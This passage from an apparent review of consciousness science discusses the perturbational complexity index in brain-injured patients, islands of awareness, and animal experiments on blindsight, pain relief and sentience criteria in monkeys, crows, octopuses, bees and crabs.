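Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate, using each patient's highest score from several places on the cortex. Of the 38 patients in MCS, 36 scored above 0.31, a sensitivity of 94.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, about 82 to 99 percent). Of the 43 vegetative patients, nine scored above the cutoff and 21 below it. The other 13 showed no measurable response to the pulse, and a lack of oxygen had injured many of them.

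In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020), a Moscow team repeated the test with 24 new patients. The people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 patients in MCS scored above 0.31, as did four of 11 vegetative patients. Across the two studies, 47 of 50 patients in MCS and 13 of 54 vegetative patients scored above 0.31.

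This sensitivity is much higher than the 38 percent that the command tests achieved in the more responsive patients of the six-centre study. The comparison probably understates PCI's advantage, because the patients in the two PCI studies were less able on average. But a few laboratories with a lot of practice did the PCI measurements, and other hospitals may do worse.

PCI does not measure intelligence. In both studies, patients in MCS plus, who show signs of language, scored no higher on average than those in MCS minus. Sinitsyn and colleagues also found that the vegetative patients with high PCI did no better on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised than those with low PCI.

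The scores of MCS minus patients give some reason to doubt Derick Wade's claim that following an object with the eyes is not evidence of awareness. If following an object were only a reflex, many patients whose diagnosis rests on it should have brain responses like those of most vegetative patients, but hardly any do.

A low score can also be wrong, because damaged cortex may not respond to a pulse even if the rest of the brain is working well. Researchers therefore use a brain scan to aim the coil at intact tissue, and test several places if they can. Researchers in Moscow could test only one place in half of their patients, because of the position of the injuries or because the patients tired, and this may have lowered some scores. Testing more places also raises the chance of crossing 0.31 by luck, so researchers should test about the same number in patients as in the benchmark group.

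### Resting EEG and other comparisons

Hospitals can record an ordinary EEG far more easily than a response to TMS. When a healthy person is awake and relaxed, alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles per second) are strong at the back of the head. In deep sleep, slow delta waves (fewer than four cycles per second) dominate. Neurologists take a nearly normal EEG as good evidence that an unresponsive patient is conscious, but a slow EEG is harder to interpret.

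*Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan et al., 2024) compared the two methods in 39 patients in MCS. Seven of the patients had a severely abnormal EEG dominated by delta waves, like that of many vegetative patients. All 39 scored above the PCI cutoff, and their scores were unrelated to the strength of their alpha or delta activity. The paper attributes this to slow waves from patches of cortex near an injury, which can be large enough to dominate the EEG while the rest of the brain works normally. Averaging the responses to many pulses removes those waves.

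The perfect score adds little to the estimate of PCI's sensitivity, because the 2016 study had already included 28 of the 40 patients enrolled, and neither of the two minimally conscious patients who scored low in that study can be among the 39. The result is still convincing evidence that a slow EEG does not rule out a complex response.

Computer programs can combine many features of the EEG into a single prediction. Casarotto and colleagues put the sensitivity of one such classifier below 70 percent, and suggest that this is partly because EEGs vary greatly among conscious patients. A newer deep-learning program agrees better with PCI. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* reports a correlation between the program's awareness score and PCI of 0.77 in brain-injured patients and 0.87 across sleep and waking. Some of this agreement is expected, because any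 two measures that are high in waking and low in deep sleep will correlate when researchers analyse both states together.

Agreement between PCI and a physically different measurement is more informative. *Measures of metabolism and complexity in the brain* compared PCI with positron emission tomography scans of how much sugar the brain uses. The methods agreed in 22 of 24 patients. Four patients who were unresponsive at the bedside had both high complexity and preserved sugar use. A technical error in their PCI scores is therefore unlikely, although both methods could be detecting healthy cortex rather than consciousness.

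Most of these patients had been injured weeks or months earlier. *Covert Brain Complexity in the Intensive Care Unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) described the first use of the method in the acute stage. A bedside examination and command tests with fMRI and EEG suggested that the patient was in a vegetative state, but the response to TMS showed signs of consciousness. The case shows that the measurement is feasible in intensive care, but one patient is not enough to establish how accurate it is in that setting.

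### What a high value shows

In the benchmark group, everyone with a brain injury was conscious, so nobody has measured how often an injured, unconscious brain scores above 0.31.

Estimates of how many vegetative patients are conscious depend considerably on the false-positive rate. In the two patient studies together, 24 percent of vegetative patients scored high. If the sensitivity is 94 percent and the false-positive rate is zero, about 26 percent of all the vegetative patients were conscious. With the same sensitivity, the estimate falls to about 17 percent if the false-positive rate is 10 percent, and to about 5 percent if it is 20 percent.

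These patients' later outcomes offer a partial check. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had improved to MCS and two had not changed. Casali and colleagues proposed another check, measuring PCI in vegetative patients who follow commands in a scanner. High scores in those patients would show that PCI detects covert consciousness from a brain response that needs no hearing or language.

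Low PCI values are hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers counted people as unconscious under midazolam or propofol if they did not respond and later remembered nothing. But the isolated forearm technique shows that some anaesthetised patients are aware and later forget it. If a few people in the unconscious group had experiences and forgot them, a person can have experiences while their PCI is low.

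PCI also owes much to *integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi, one of Casali's co-authors, developed. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts produce more information together than they would separately, a quantity called Φ (phi). PCI does not measure Φ, which researchers can calculate only for very simple systems. The success of PCI fits the theory, but it also fits others, such as global workspace theory, which predicts that many different areas of a conscious brain communicate with each other. A person can reject integrated information theory and still accept PCI because of its results in the benchmark group.

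Tononi's theory itself implies that a complex response is not always a sign of experience. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* simulated a human brain on a computer and stimulated it with a virtual pulse. PCI was high when the settings resembled waking and low when they resembled deep sleep or anaesthesia. Few people would say that the simulation had experiences, and under the theory it had none, because a conventional computer has the wrong physical structure. Inferring experience from PCI therefore depends on already knowing that the score comes from a living human brain.

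Casarotto and colleagues conclude only that vegetative patients with high scores may keep a "capacity for consciousness". A pulse shows what the cortex can do when stimulated, but a damaged brain might have that ability without using it. Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) suggest in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* that recordings without a pulse may better reflect what the brain is doing at the time.

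The "capacity" that PCI tracks seems to be the brain's ability to support experience in its present state. It cannot be just the ability to become conscious later, because a healthy person in deep sleep has that ability and still scores low. Healthy people whose brains are in a state that could support experience are nearly always having experiences, even if only dreams. We don't know whether the same is true after a severe brain injury, so a high score in a silent patient is strong but incomplete evidence that the patient is conscious now.

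### Islands of awareness

PCI could in principle detect a mind that no other test can. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) defines an *island of awareness* as a stream of experience that sensory input does not shape and movement cannot express. A locked-in patient is not an island, because they can still hear and see.

Patients with the most severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, come close to this state for a while. They lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead even though their brains are intact. Some recover and remember having been vividly conscious. In a true island the separation is permanent, so no later report is possible.

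Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates:

- **A brain outside the body.** In 2019, researchers removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some functions of the cells for several hours. They saw no activity across the brain as a whole, but the fluid they used contained a substance that suppresses it.
- **A cerebral organoid.** Scientists grow these small structures from human stem cells. Some produce electrical waves that resemble parts of a premature baby's EEG.
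- **A disconnected hemisphere.** In a *hemispherotomy*, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections of a damaged half of the brain and leaving it in the skull with its blood supply.

The disconnected hemisphere is the easiest to study. The other hemisphere lets the patient talk and behave as a conscious person, so the question is whether the disconnected one supports a second, silent stream of experience.

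*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* examined the EEGs of ten children before and after hemispherotomy. Afterwards, while the children were awake, the connected side showed a normal waking pattern and the isolated side showed slow waves typical of deep sleep. One measure of the balance between slow and fast activity on the isolated side reached values found in deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

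In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after a hemispherotomy. In eight of them, the isolated side was intact enough to analyse. The default-mode network is a group of brain areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in parts of this network still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people, but the opposing changes that healthy brains show in areas outside the network were weaker. Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and do not claim that the isolated hemispheres were aware.

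The slow waves in the isolated hemisphere make awareness there less likely but do not rule it out, since some minimally conscious patients also have an EEG full of slow waves. Measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI) there would be more informative, but Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy is risky. They also leave open whether the brainstem and thalamus only keep the cortex active or are part of what produces experience. If they are part of it, an isolated hemisphere could not be conscious, however complex its activity.

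*Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, by researchers at GIGA-Consciousness in Liège, questions the use of complexity measures to detect awareness in an isolated hemisphere. A high score would show that the hemisphere's response is complex. But inferring awareness from that score relies on a cutoff set using whole, connected brains, and an isolated hemisphere can never give the report that would confirm the inference.

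### Rats and mice

Animals cannot report their experiences either, but researchers can still compare an animal's brain in different states. In rodents, they usually stimulate the cortex with an implanted electrode instead of a magnetic coil, and use the state-transition version of PCI.

*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reports that the response of rats' brains to electrical stimulation was highly complex when the rats were awake and far simpler under propofol or sevoflurane. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports the same effect for another anaesthetic, isoflurane. The average complexity score of 31 mice fell from 45.5 when awake to 16.5 under the drug, and every mouse's score fell. Matias Cavelli and colleagues (2023)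 found that rats and mice, like people, score lower in dreamless sleep than when they are awake or in the sleep stage associated with dreaming.

These experiments also help explain why complexity falls. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, neurons in the cortex tend to fall silent briefly after being active. When the pulse activates them, this silence stops the chain of effects before it can reach other areas and return. This seems to happen in both rodents and humans, so their similar scores probably have a similar cause.

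Arena and colleagues also tested ketamine in rats. Unlike people, who can describe their dreams after ketamine, rats cannot report what they experienced, so nobody can check whether a rat's complexity score matches its experience.

### Macaques

Researchers have studied macaques mainly by scanning their brains at rest. fMRI shows which areas are active together, and this pattern changes from moment to moment. In awake monkeys, the brain moves through many patterns, including some that differ considerably from the physical connections between areas. Under anaesthesia, it moves through fewer patterns and spends more time in those that follow the physical connections. Sleeping people and patients with disorders of consciousness show a similar change.

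Shannon entropy is one measure of this variety. If a brain divides its time equally among six patterns, the entropy is log₂6, or about 2.6 bits. If it spends 75 percent of its time in one pattern and 5 percent in each of the other five, the entropy falls to about 1.4 bits.

Stimulating the brain is a stronger test than watching it, because it shows whether behaviour and brain patterns change together. In 2022, Jordy Tasserie, Béchir Jarraya and colleagues implanted electrodes in the central thalamus of macaques. Anaesthetised monkeys showed signs of waking when the current was switched on, and the signs disappeared when it was switched off. The stimulation also restored a wide range of brain patterns and the response to the global rule in the local-global tone test. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus had none of these effects.

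A weak current through the scalp has less consistent effects. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation modulates primate brain dynamics across states of consciousness*, Hoffner, Castro and colleagues (2025) applied a 2-milliampere current for 20 minutes to two awake macaques and two under deep propofol anaesthesia. They placed one electrode over the prefrontal cortex and the other at the back of the head.

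When the negative electrode was at the front, the awake monkeys' brain patterns became more like those under anaesthesia. Entropy fell, and the monkeys spent more time in the pattern closest to the brain's physical connections. Yet their behaviour did not visibly change, and they kept their eyes on the target at least 98 percent of the time on average. In the anaesthetised monkeys, with the positive electrode at the front, the same strength of current weakened the link between brain patterns and physical connections, but the animals showed no sign of waking.

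The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only two monkeys in each state. Still, the effects suggest that the brain patterns can shift somewhat in either direction without a visible change in wakefulness. The patterns are therefore better evidence of a difference between waking and deep anaesthesia than of small changes in consciousness. Alternatively, the monkeys' experience may have changed, but staring at a target was too simple a task to reveal it.

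### Why the human cutoff does not transfer to an octopus or a bee

All of these animal studies compare a state in which researchers presume the animal is conscious with one in which they presume it is not. Complexity falls when a rat or monkey loses responsiveness, as it does in humans, but the studies do not test whether the awake animal is conscious. Mammals' behaviour and the similarity of their brains to ours support the presumption that they are conscious when awake, whereas it is disputed whether an octopus or a bee is conscious at all.

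The cutoff of 0.31 was also set for a particular procedure, with a magnetic pulse through a human skull, some 60 electrodes, a model of the human cortex and a window of 300 milliseconds. Even the mouse's average of 45.5 cannot be placed on that scale. The coil used in Moscow most strongly affects an area of 0.68 square centimetres, far larger than a bee's whole brain. An octopus has no cortex, and most of its neurons are in its arms, so researchers would first have to decide where to stimulate and what to record.

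Setting a new cutoff for octopuses would require some octopuses known to be conscious and others known not to be. With humans, researchers learned who was conscious from people's own reports. Bayne and colleagues warn that measures validated in human adults may miss consciousness in a very different nervous system or indicate it where there is none, although they would take similar results from a well-tested measure as highly suggestive. Researchers could anaesthetise a bee and look for a fall in complexity, but anaesthetics disrupt communication between neurons in any case, so the fall would look the same in a bee that feels something when awake and in one that never does.

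## Animal experiments that stand in for verbal report

Researchers cannot set a complexity cutoff for an octopus, but they can use what it learns, chooses and avoids in place of a report. First they have to check that the animal is not just responding to cues from people. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the people around him. Hans got 89 percent of answers right when his owner knew the answer, and 6 percent when his owner did not. People unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which cued him to stop.

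The owner was sincere, like most of the helpers in facilitated communication. The remedy is also the same, which is to ensure that nobody the animal can see or hear knows the right answer. Laboratories now often have a computer show the pictures and deliver the rewards. The computer should also choose the order at random, because an animal can learn that the reward usually alternates between left and right. If a person has to judge the behaviour, they should not know which treatment the animal received.

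### Why solving problems is not enough

Blind testing rules out a human source for the answers, but it doesn't show whether an intelligent animal has any experience. Common octopuses, for example, can work out how to open an unfamiliar transparent box with a crab inside, which is good evidence of intelligence. But people can drive a familiar route while thinking about something else, as Crump and Birch point out in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, and they can learn the rules of a grammar without being aware of them.

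More informative experiments use tasks in which people respond differently depending on whether they saw a stimulus. In an example from Crump and Birch, people are shown the word "SPICE" and then asked to complete "SPI…" with a different word. They tend to write something like "SPIKE" if the first word was on the screen long enough to see, but "SPICE" if it flashed by too briefly. Their answers indicate whether they saw the word, even if nobody asks them. An animal experiment needs a similar contrast that doesn't depend on words.

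### Monkeys that locate lights but classify them as absent

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for such a contrast in macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. People with this damage are blind in the opposite half of their visual field, and some have blindsight. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, a light flashed in one of four corners of a touchscreen, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. In the second, some trials had no flash, and on those trials the monkey had to touch a white square that meant "blank".

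| Task | Flash on the normal side | Flash on the affected side |
|---|---|---|
| Touch where the light was | Touches the right place | Touches the right place over 90% of the time |
| Touch the light, or the white square if there was none | Touches the right place | Touches the white square |

The monkeys treated lights they could locate as absent, much as a person with blindsight might point to a light and deny seeing it. All three monkeys in a follow-up study, Cowey and Stoerig's *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), did the same.

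The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that the monkeys might have seen the lights consciously in the first task and missed them in the second. The second task has an extra rule to remember, which might have led them to concentrate on their good side. In the early experiments most flashes also appeared on that side, though Cowey and Stoerig later corrected this. The evidence from humans for the memory explanation is weak. As Allen-Hermanson reports it, people who had to remember a difficult series of numbers were *more* easily distracted by irrelevant faces, which suggests that they noticed more of what they were not attending to. Allen-Hermanson also doubts that damage to the visual cortex would impair working memory.

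However, he agrees that the two tasks do not prove blindsight. He is puzzled that the monkeys did not use the ability from the first task in the second, since touching the light would still have earned a reward. He suspects that trying to see consciously suppresses blindsight, which would fit the fact that human patients usually have to be coaxed into guessing. He proposes asking the monkey for both responses to the same flash.

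A later experiment tested five healthy rhesus monkeys instead of animals with brain damage. The monkeys did a location task and a detection task with identical images, while a technique called visual masking made the images hard to process. The monkeys could still touch the positions of images they failed to report.

The strongest explanation that doesn't involve consciousness is consistent with all these results. A monkey's brain may have one route that guides the hand and another that sorts scenes into "something" and "nothing", with no experience in either. Cowey and Stoerig can reply that the same damage has the same effects in people, who also lose the experience of seeing. That is a good argument when the animal is a close relative of ours, but it relies on the similarity between the two species as much as on the tasks.

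### Opposite responses to long and brief cues

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, summarise an experiment in which seen and unseen cues push behaviour in opposite directions. In one version, 36 people guessed which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star appeared beside one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When it appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask, they said they had not seen it and did worse than chance, because the star seemed to draw them towards the wrong chest.

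Rhesus monkeys showed the same pattern. They learned the rule when the stars were visible, but when the stars were brief, they chose correctly only 43.5 percent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. That is close to 50 percent, but luck would produce a result like it only about once in 5,500 experiments. If a computer picks the side at random each time, a monkey that always looks left or repeats its last choice will still be right about half the time. The trials therefore count as independent, unlike those in Cruse's 2011 EEG study.

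A second version measured how fast the subjects located a target. Monkeys and people were both faster after a star shown for 250 milliseconds than after an uninformative cue of the same duration, but slower after a brief star than after a brief uninformative cue. The whole study included four monkeys and 145 people.

The best non-conscious explanation is that a longer cue is also a stronger signal. Any flash may draw attention automatically, but perhaps only a strong signal lasts long enough in the brain to support learning. A weak cue would then only trigger the automatic response, while a strong one would let the monkeys override it with the learned rule. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, considers this explanation as consistent with the monkeys' results as one that involves awareness.

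Ben-Haim and colleagues could separate awareness from signal strength in people. Partway through the experiment, they told some participants that stars were briefly appearing. Many then began to see them and did nearly as well as people shown the stars for longer. The signal was no stronger than before, so awareness seems to explain the improvement. In another version, they told people the rule at the start so that no one had to learn it, and performance still depended on whether people reported seeing the star.

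Monkeys can't be told to look out for a brief star, so the crucial comparison could be made only in humans. Crump and Birch find the inference from people to macaques persuasive because the two brains are so similar, but they would not accept it for bees, crabs or octopuses. Gutfreund calls the argument circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a human also feels like one, which was the original question. "Circular" seems too strong, because the human results link a pattern of behaviour to awareness, and the monkeys could have failed to show that pattern. But he is right that the experiment cannot test whether the link holds in monkeys.

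Robert Hampton (2021), in *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, adds that the result is not a true double dissociation, the standard evidence for two separate mental systems. A double dissociation would require two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, but Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only the cue's length in one kind of task. Hampton also asks why people should need consciousness to look away from a star when they can learn grammar without it. He thinks researchers first need a theory of what consciousness does.

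Crump and Birch propose a more practical test, in which researchers gradually lengthen the cue and look for a sudden change in performance, for example at about 50 milliseconds. They could then check whether the change comes at the same length in quite different tasks, such as learning across a gap in time or combining sight with touch. If longer cues only strengthened the signal, different tasks should improve at different lengths, so a shared threshold would suggest that one distinctive kind of processing had begun. Crump and Birch would find this convincing even in a bee. A shared threshold would be much better evidence than a result from a single task, though someone who shares Gutfreund's view could still say that the processing involves no experience.

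### Crow neurons that follow the bird's answer

Birds have no layered cerebral cortex, which some researchers consider necessary for consciousness. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, trained two crows to report whether they had detected a visual stimulus. The stimulus was sometimes clear, sometimes so faint that the crows often missed it, and sometimes absent. After a delay, the bird saw one of two coloured signals. One required a response if the bird had detected the stimulus, and the other required a response if it had not.

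During the delay the crow did not know which colour was coming, so it could not prepare a movement. Any brain activity that distinguished "yes" from "no" then had to reflect what the bird had detected. The researchers recorded single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region with a role like that of the human prefrontal cortex. Activity at first varied mainly with the physical strength of the stimulus, but later it varied with the crow's answer, even when the same faint stimulus led to "yes" on one trial and "no" on another.

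Gutfreund proposes instead that these neurons represent a decision. When a subject gives different answers to the same faint stimulus, some internal difference must produce them, even if the subject is an animal or a machine without experience. Researchers have found comparable signals in monkeys and rodents without calling them signs of consciousness. The delayed rule excludes preparation for a movement as an explanation, but not a decision that the bird stores and uses later.

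Nieder and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness. Their claim is closer to what Ned Block called access, and it is well supported in that form because the crow holds information in memory and uses it flexibly under a rule that arrives later. SelfAwarePatterns' *The consciousness of crows* (2020), a blog post on the study, also takes the task as evidence of cognitive access. The experiment shows that a brain without a layered cortex can do this, which removes one reason for denying consciousness to birds. But it lacks the contrast that makes the monkey experiments interesting, because nobody tested whether the stimulus could still guide the crow's behaviour when the crow answered "no", as a light guides the hand in blindsight.

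### Octopuses and relief from injury

Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment tested whether an octopus minds being injured. Injured animals often pull away by reflex, and even a severed octopus arm withdraws from a pinch, so Crook studied what octopuses learned about places. Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* describes how Crook let a Bock's pygmy octopus explore two chambers, one with striped walls and one with spotted walls, and noted which it preferred. The next day she injected it with acetic acid, which stings, and confined it to its favourite chamber. Some octopuses later received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before going into the other chamber. Each group had seven or eight animals.

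| Injections | Later choice of chamber |
|---|---|
| Saline only | No change |
| Acid only | Avoided the former favourite |
| Acid, then lidocaine | Preferred the chamber linked to lidocaine |
| Saline, then lidocaine | No change |
| Acid, then saline | Not tested |

The octopuses also groomed the injected spot with their beaks, stripping away some skin, and stopped when they got lidocaine. Recordings from the nerves between the arms and the brain showed prolonged activity after the acid, and lidocaine silenced that activity.

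These results rule out an arm reflex, because an isolated arm cannot learn to avoid a chamber with spots on the wall. They also make it unlikely that octopuses simply like lidocaine, since uninjured ones did not seek it. But Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that the octopuses might have preferred the second chamber without any relief from the drug, because they had learned to avoid the first and the sting may have been fading by the time they entered the second. Only a group that received acid and then saline could show how much the lidocaine added. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) repeats the point, and considers the results consistent with pain relief being rewarding.

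Even with that group, a non-conscious explanation would remain. The brain could lower the value it gives to a place when it receives damage signals, and raise it when they end, without the animal feeling anything. Lidocaine makes this explanation harder to rule out because it blocks the nerves near the injury. Schnell and colleagues note that a preference for lidocaine shows, at a minimum, that an animal is motivated to end the damage signals. A preference for a drug that acts on brain areas involved in pain would be better evidence that the animal wants the feeling to stop.

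### Fish, bees and crabs

Lynne Sneddon's work with zebrafish includes a comparison much like the one missing from Crook's study. The fish preferred a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one, even after an injection of acid. When Sneddon dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare tank, the acid-injected fish spent more time there, while fish injected with saline stayed with the plants. Injury alone did not drive the fish into the bare tank, so the painkiller must have mattered, and the injured fish gave up time in their preferred tank to get it.

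The best experiments on bees make them choose between conflicting motives. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees feeders with different amounts of sugar, some of them uncomfortably hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when cooler ones offered as much sugar, but accepted the heat more often when the cooler ones offered less. They could tell the feeders apart by colour, so they seem to have weighed remembered heat against remembered sugar. A reflex would have made them avoid the heat equally, however much sugar the cooler feeders offered.

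A 2025 study in *Science* by José Romero-González and colleagues tested whether a good mood can spread between bumblebees. Bees first learned that one colour meant sugar and another did not, and then saw colours in between. Bees that had just been with a nestmate put in a "positive" state by an unexpected treat decided faster and were more likely to treat the in-between colours as signs of sugar. Seeing the nestmate was enough, so the effect does not depend on touch or on passing food. Researchers use such responses to ambiguous cues to measure optimism in animals that cannot describe a mood. But seeing an excited nestmate might change a bee's brain chemistry and make it readier to feed without the bee feeling anything. The experiment is stronger evidence for a lasting state that changes many decisions than for a feeling.

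Experiments on crabs have had mixed results. In Barr and Elwood's *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (2024), crabs that received acid in one leg rubbed it and held it off the floor, and some cast the leg off. Morphine did not reduce these reactions. Barr and Elwood conclude that morphine is not a painkiller for these crabs, but they still count the targeted rubbing as evidence of pain. This is reasonable because a drug developed for mammals may not work on a crab's nervous system. However, it would be less reasonable to count a success with morphine as evidence for pain while ignoring every failure.

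### Eight criteria for sentience

None of these experiments is decisive alone, so reviewers combine them. The best-known attempt is a London School of Economics report by Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021), *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*. It drew on more than 300 studies of animals such as octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters, and informed a change in British law. The report defines *sentience* as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger or warmth. This is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a creature might in principle experience colours without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant.

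The reviewers used eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. For each one they graded how confident they were that the animal meets it:

- *Very high* means that there is no room for reasonable doubt.
- *High* means that there is good evidence, and that any evidence against it is clearly weaker.
- *Medium* means that there are concerns about the quality or amount of evidence, or contrary evidence that is not clearly weaker.
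- *Low* means that there is too little good evidence, or that it is too evenly balanced.

*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) grades the evidence for sentience by how many criteria an animal meets with high or very high confidence. It uses a separate label for questions that nobody had studied. True crabs met five criteria, which counts as "strong" evidence, while lobsters and crayfish met three, which counts as "substantial".

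A grade of "very high" means that the animal almost certainly has a particular feature, such as sensors that respond to damage. An animal without feelings could also have such sensors, so the grade does not mean that the animal is very probably sentient.

### The octopus, criterion by criterion

Schnell and colleagues later updated the part of the review that covers octopuses and their relatives.

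| Criterion | Evidence in octopuses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, which are sensors for damaging stimuli | Some nerve cells in the arms fire only at damaging pressure | Very high |
| 2. Brain regions that combine the senses | The vertical lobe receives input from the eyes, arms, mouth and body | Very high |
| 3. Connections from the nociceptors to those regions | Damage signals travel towards the brain, but nobody has traced them to the vertical lobe | High |
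| 4. Painkillers or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | Lidocaine stops the grooming of an acid injection | High |
| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | Octopuses hesitate when food comes with a risk, but no study had proper controls | Medium |
| 6. Flexible protection of a wound | They hold the injury in the beak and wrap other arms around it | Very high |
| 7. Learning beyond simple conditioning | They can learn that the rewarded and unrewarded options have swapped | Very high |
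| 8. Valuing pain relief when injured | Crook's experiment | Medium |

The bees' choice between hot and cool feeders addresses the fifth criterion. Octopuses stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, but nobody has tested whether they would put up with more stings for a better meal. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the octopuses just became more sensitive after being stung. Hungry cuttlefish react less to some vibrations that resemble a predator's. They may be accepting more risk to get food, or hunger may have made them worse at detecting threats.

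Octopuses have high or very high grades on six of the eight criteria. The abstract of the updated review gives the total as seven. The missing control in Crook's study may explain the difference, because a "high" on the eighth criterion would bring the total to seven. The summary also lists four criteria each for cuttlefish and squid, but by their individual grades cuttlefish meet six and squid five. That puts cuttlefish level with octopuses, although no one has tested whether cuttlefish value pain relief. Nautiluses meet only one criterion, mainly because few people have studied them.

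Counting criteria also hides their overlap. The third criterion joins the first two, and lidocaine's effect on grooming supports both the fourth and the eighth. Suppose an animal has a 20 percent probability of being sentient before any evidence is considered, and each criterion it meets is twice as likely to be met by a sentient animal as by one that is not. Meeting six independent criteria would raise the probability to 94 percent. If the six overlapped enough to be worth only three independent ones, it would rise to 67 percent. Nobody can measure that factor of two for an octopus, for the same reason that nobody can set a complexity cutoff for octopuses.

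Schnell and colleagues say that no criterion proves sentience, that the grades involve expert judgement, and that the aim is to apply to other animals the standards already accepted for rats and mice. The list does this well, but it is weaker as an answer to sceptics like Gutfreund, since most of its items don't contrast felt and unfelt versions of the same ability. The seventh comes closest to such a contrast, because it gives extra weight to types of learning that people seem to manage mainly when they are aware of what they are learning, such as linking two events separated by a gap in time.

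### Training in place of instructions

Some of the same behaviours count as evidence in patients. The sixth criterion and the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised both give credit for attending to the painful spot but not for pulling away from pain. Nobody doubts that a human brain can be conscious, but for an octopus the behaviour has to help establish that.

Animals have a great practical advantage over patients because they can move. A monkey can do hundreds of trials in which the correct answer is chosen at random, and researchers can repeat the experiment with a drug, a different cue or an added control group. The results therefore leave much less statistical doubt than a few minutes of usable EEG from a patient. Hardly anyone disputes that Ben-Haim's monkeys responded differently to long and brief cues, but researchers disagree about what the difference means, and more trials will not settle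 that disagreement.

Researchers can tell a patient who understands language what to do, but a monkey or a crow has to learn the task through rewards, often over many sessions. Long practice can turn a deliberate act into a habit that needs little awareness, so the trained response may no longer depend on what the animal was aware of while learning it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the task after training and looking at the animal's first few responses, before it can learn from new rewards. The crows' coloured signal also helps, because the bird cannot use one fixed movement to mean "yes". Crook's octopuses needed no training to groom the injected spot. Researchers can tell a person that a faint star is there and watch performance change while the picture stays the same, but nobody has found a way to do that with an animal.

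## Arguments from human tests to animal minds

A missing report or response is weak evidence of a missing mind, and this is the clearest lesson that patients offer about animals. Many patients who could not squeeze a hand on request later proved to be conscious. In the six-centre study, the brain tests for command following missed most of the patients who had followed commands or spoken at the bedside. Those patients had a chance of passing, but an octopus, conscious or not, would fail a test given in English, so its failure should not change anyone's estimate of whether it is conscious.

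A positive result is harder to apply to animals. When a patient who cannot communicate shows the brain activity of someone imagining tennis, doctors already know that the patient was conscious before the injury. They also know roughly what the signal means, because they have recorded it in people who could say what they were doing. Researchers testing an octopus don't know how likely it is to be conscious in the first place, or what a given brain signal means.

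Suppose that, before a test, estimates of the chance that a patient is conscious range from 15 to 25 percent, and that a positive result is five to ten times as likely in a conscious patient as in an unconscious one. After a positive result, the estimates would range from 47 to 77 percent. For an octopus, reasonable people might put the initial chance anywhere from 5 to 90 percent, and might think a positive result 1.5 to 10 times as likely in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. Their estimates after a positive result would range from 7 to 99 percent, so the test would do little to settle their disagreement.

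One advantage of the octopus is that its brain is undamaged. Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, concede that severe injury might change how long brain responses last, which would make a patient's signals harder to compare with a healthy person's. They also expect any consciousness in the vegetative state to be fragmented, perhaps like delirium or dreaming.

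### Consciousness as a natural kind

Shea and Bayne propose studying consciousness the way medicine studied hepatitis. Doctors first recognised hepatitis from signs such as jaundice and fever. They then noticed patterns in the cases, which Bayne and Shea describe in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*. One variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and often followed blood transfusions. Different viruses turned out to explain the patterns, and doctors can now use a test for the virus to correct a diagnosis based on symptoms.

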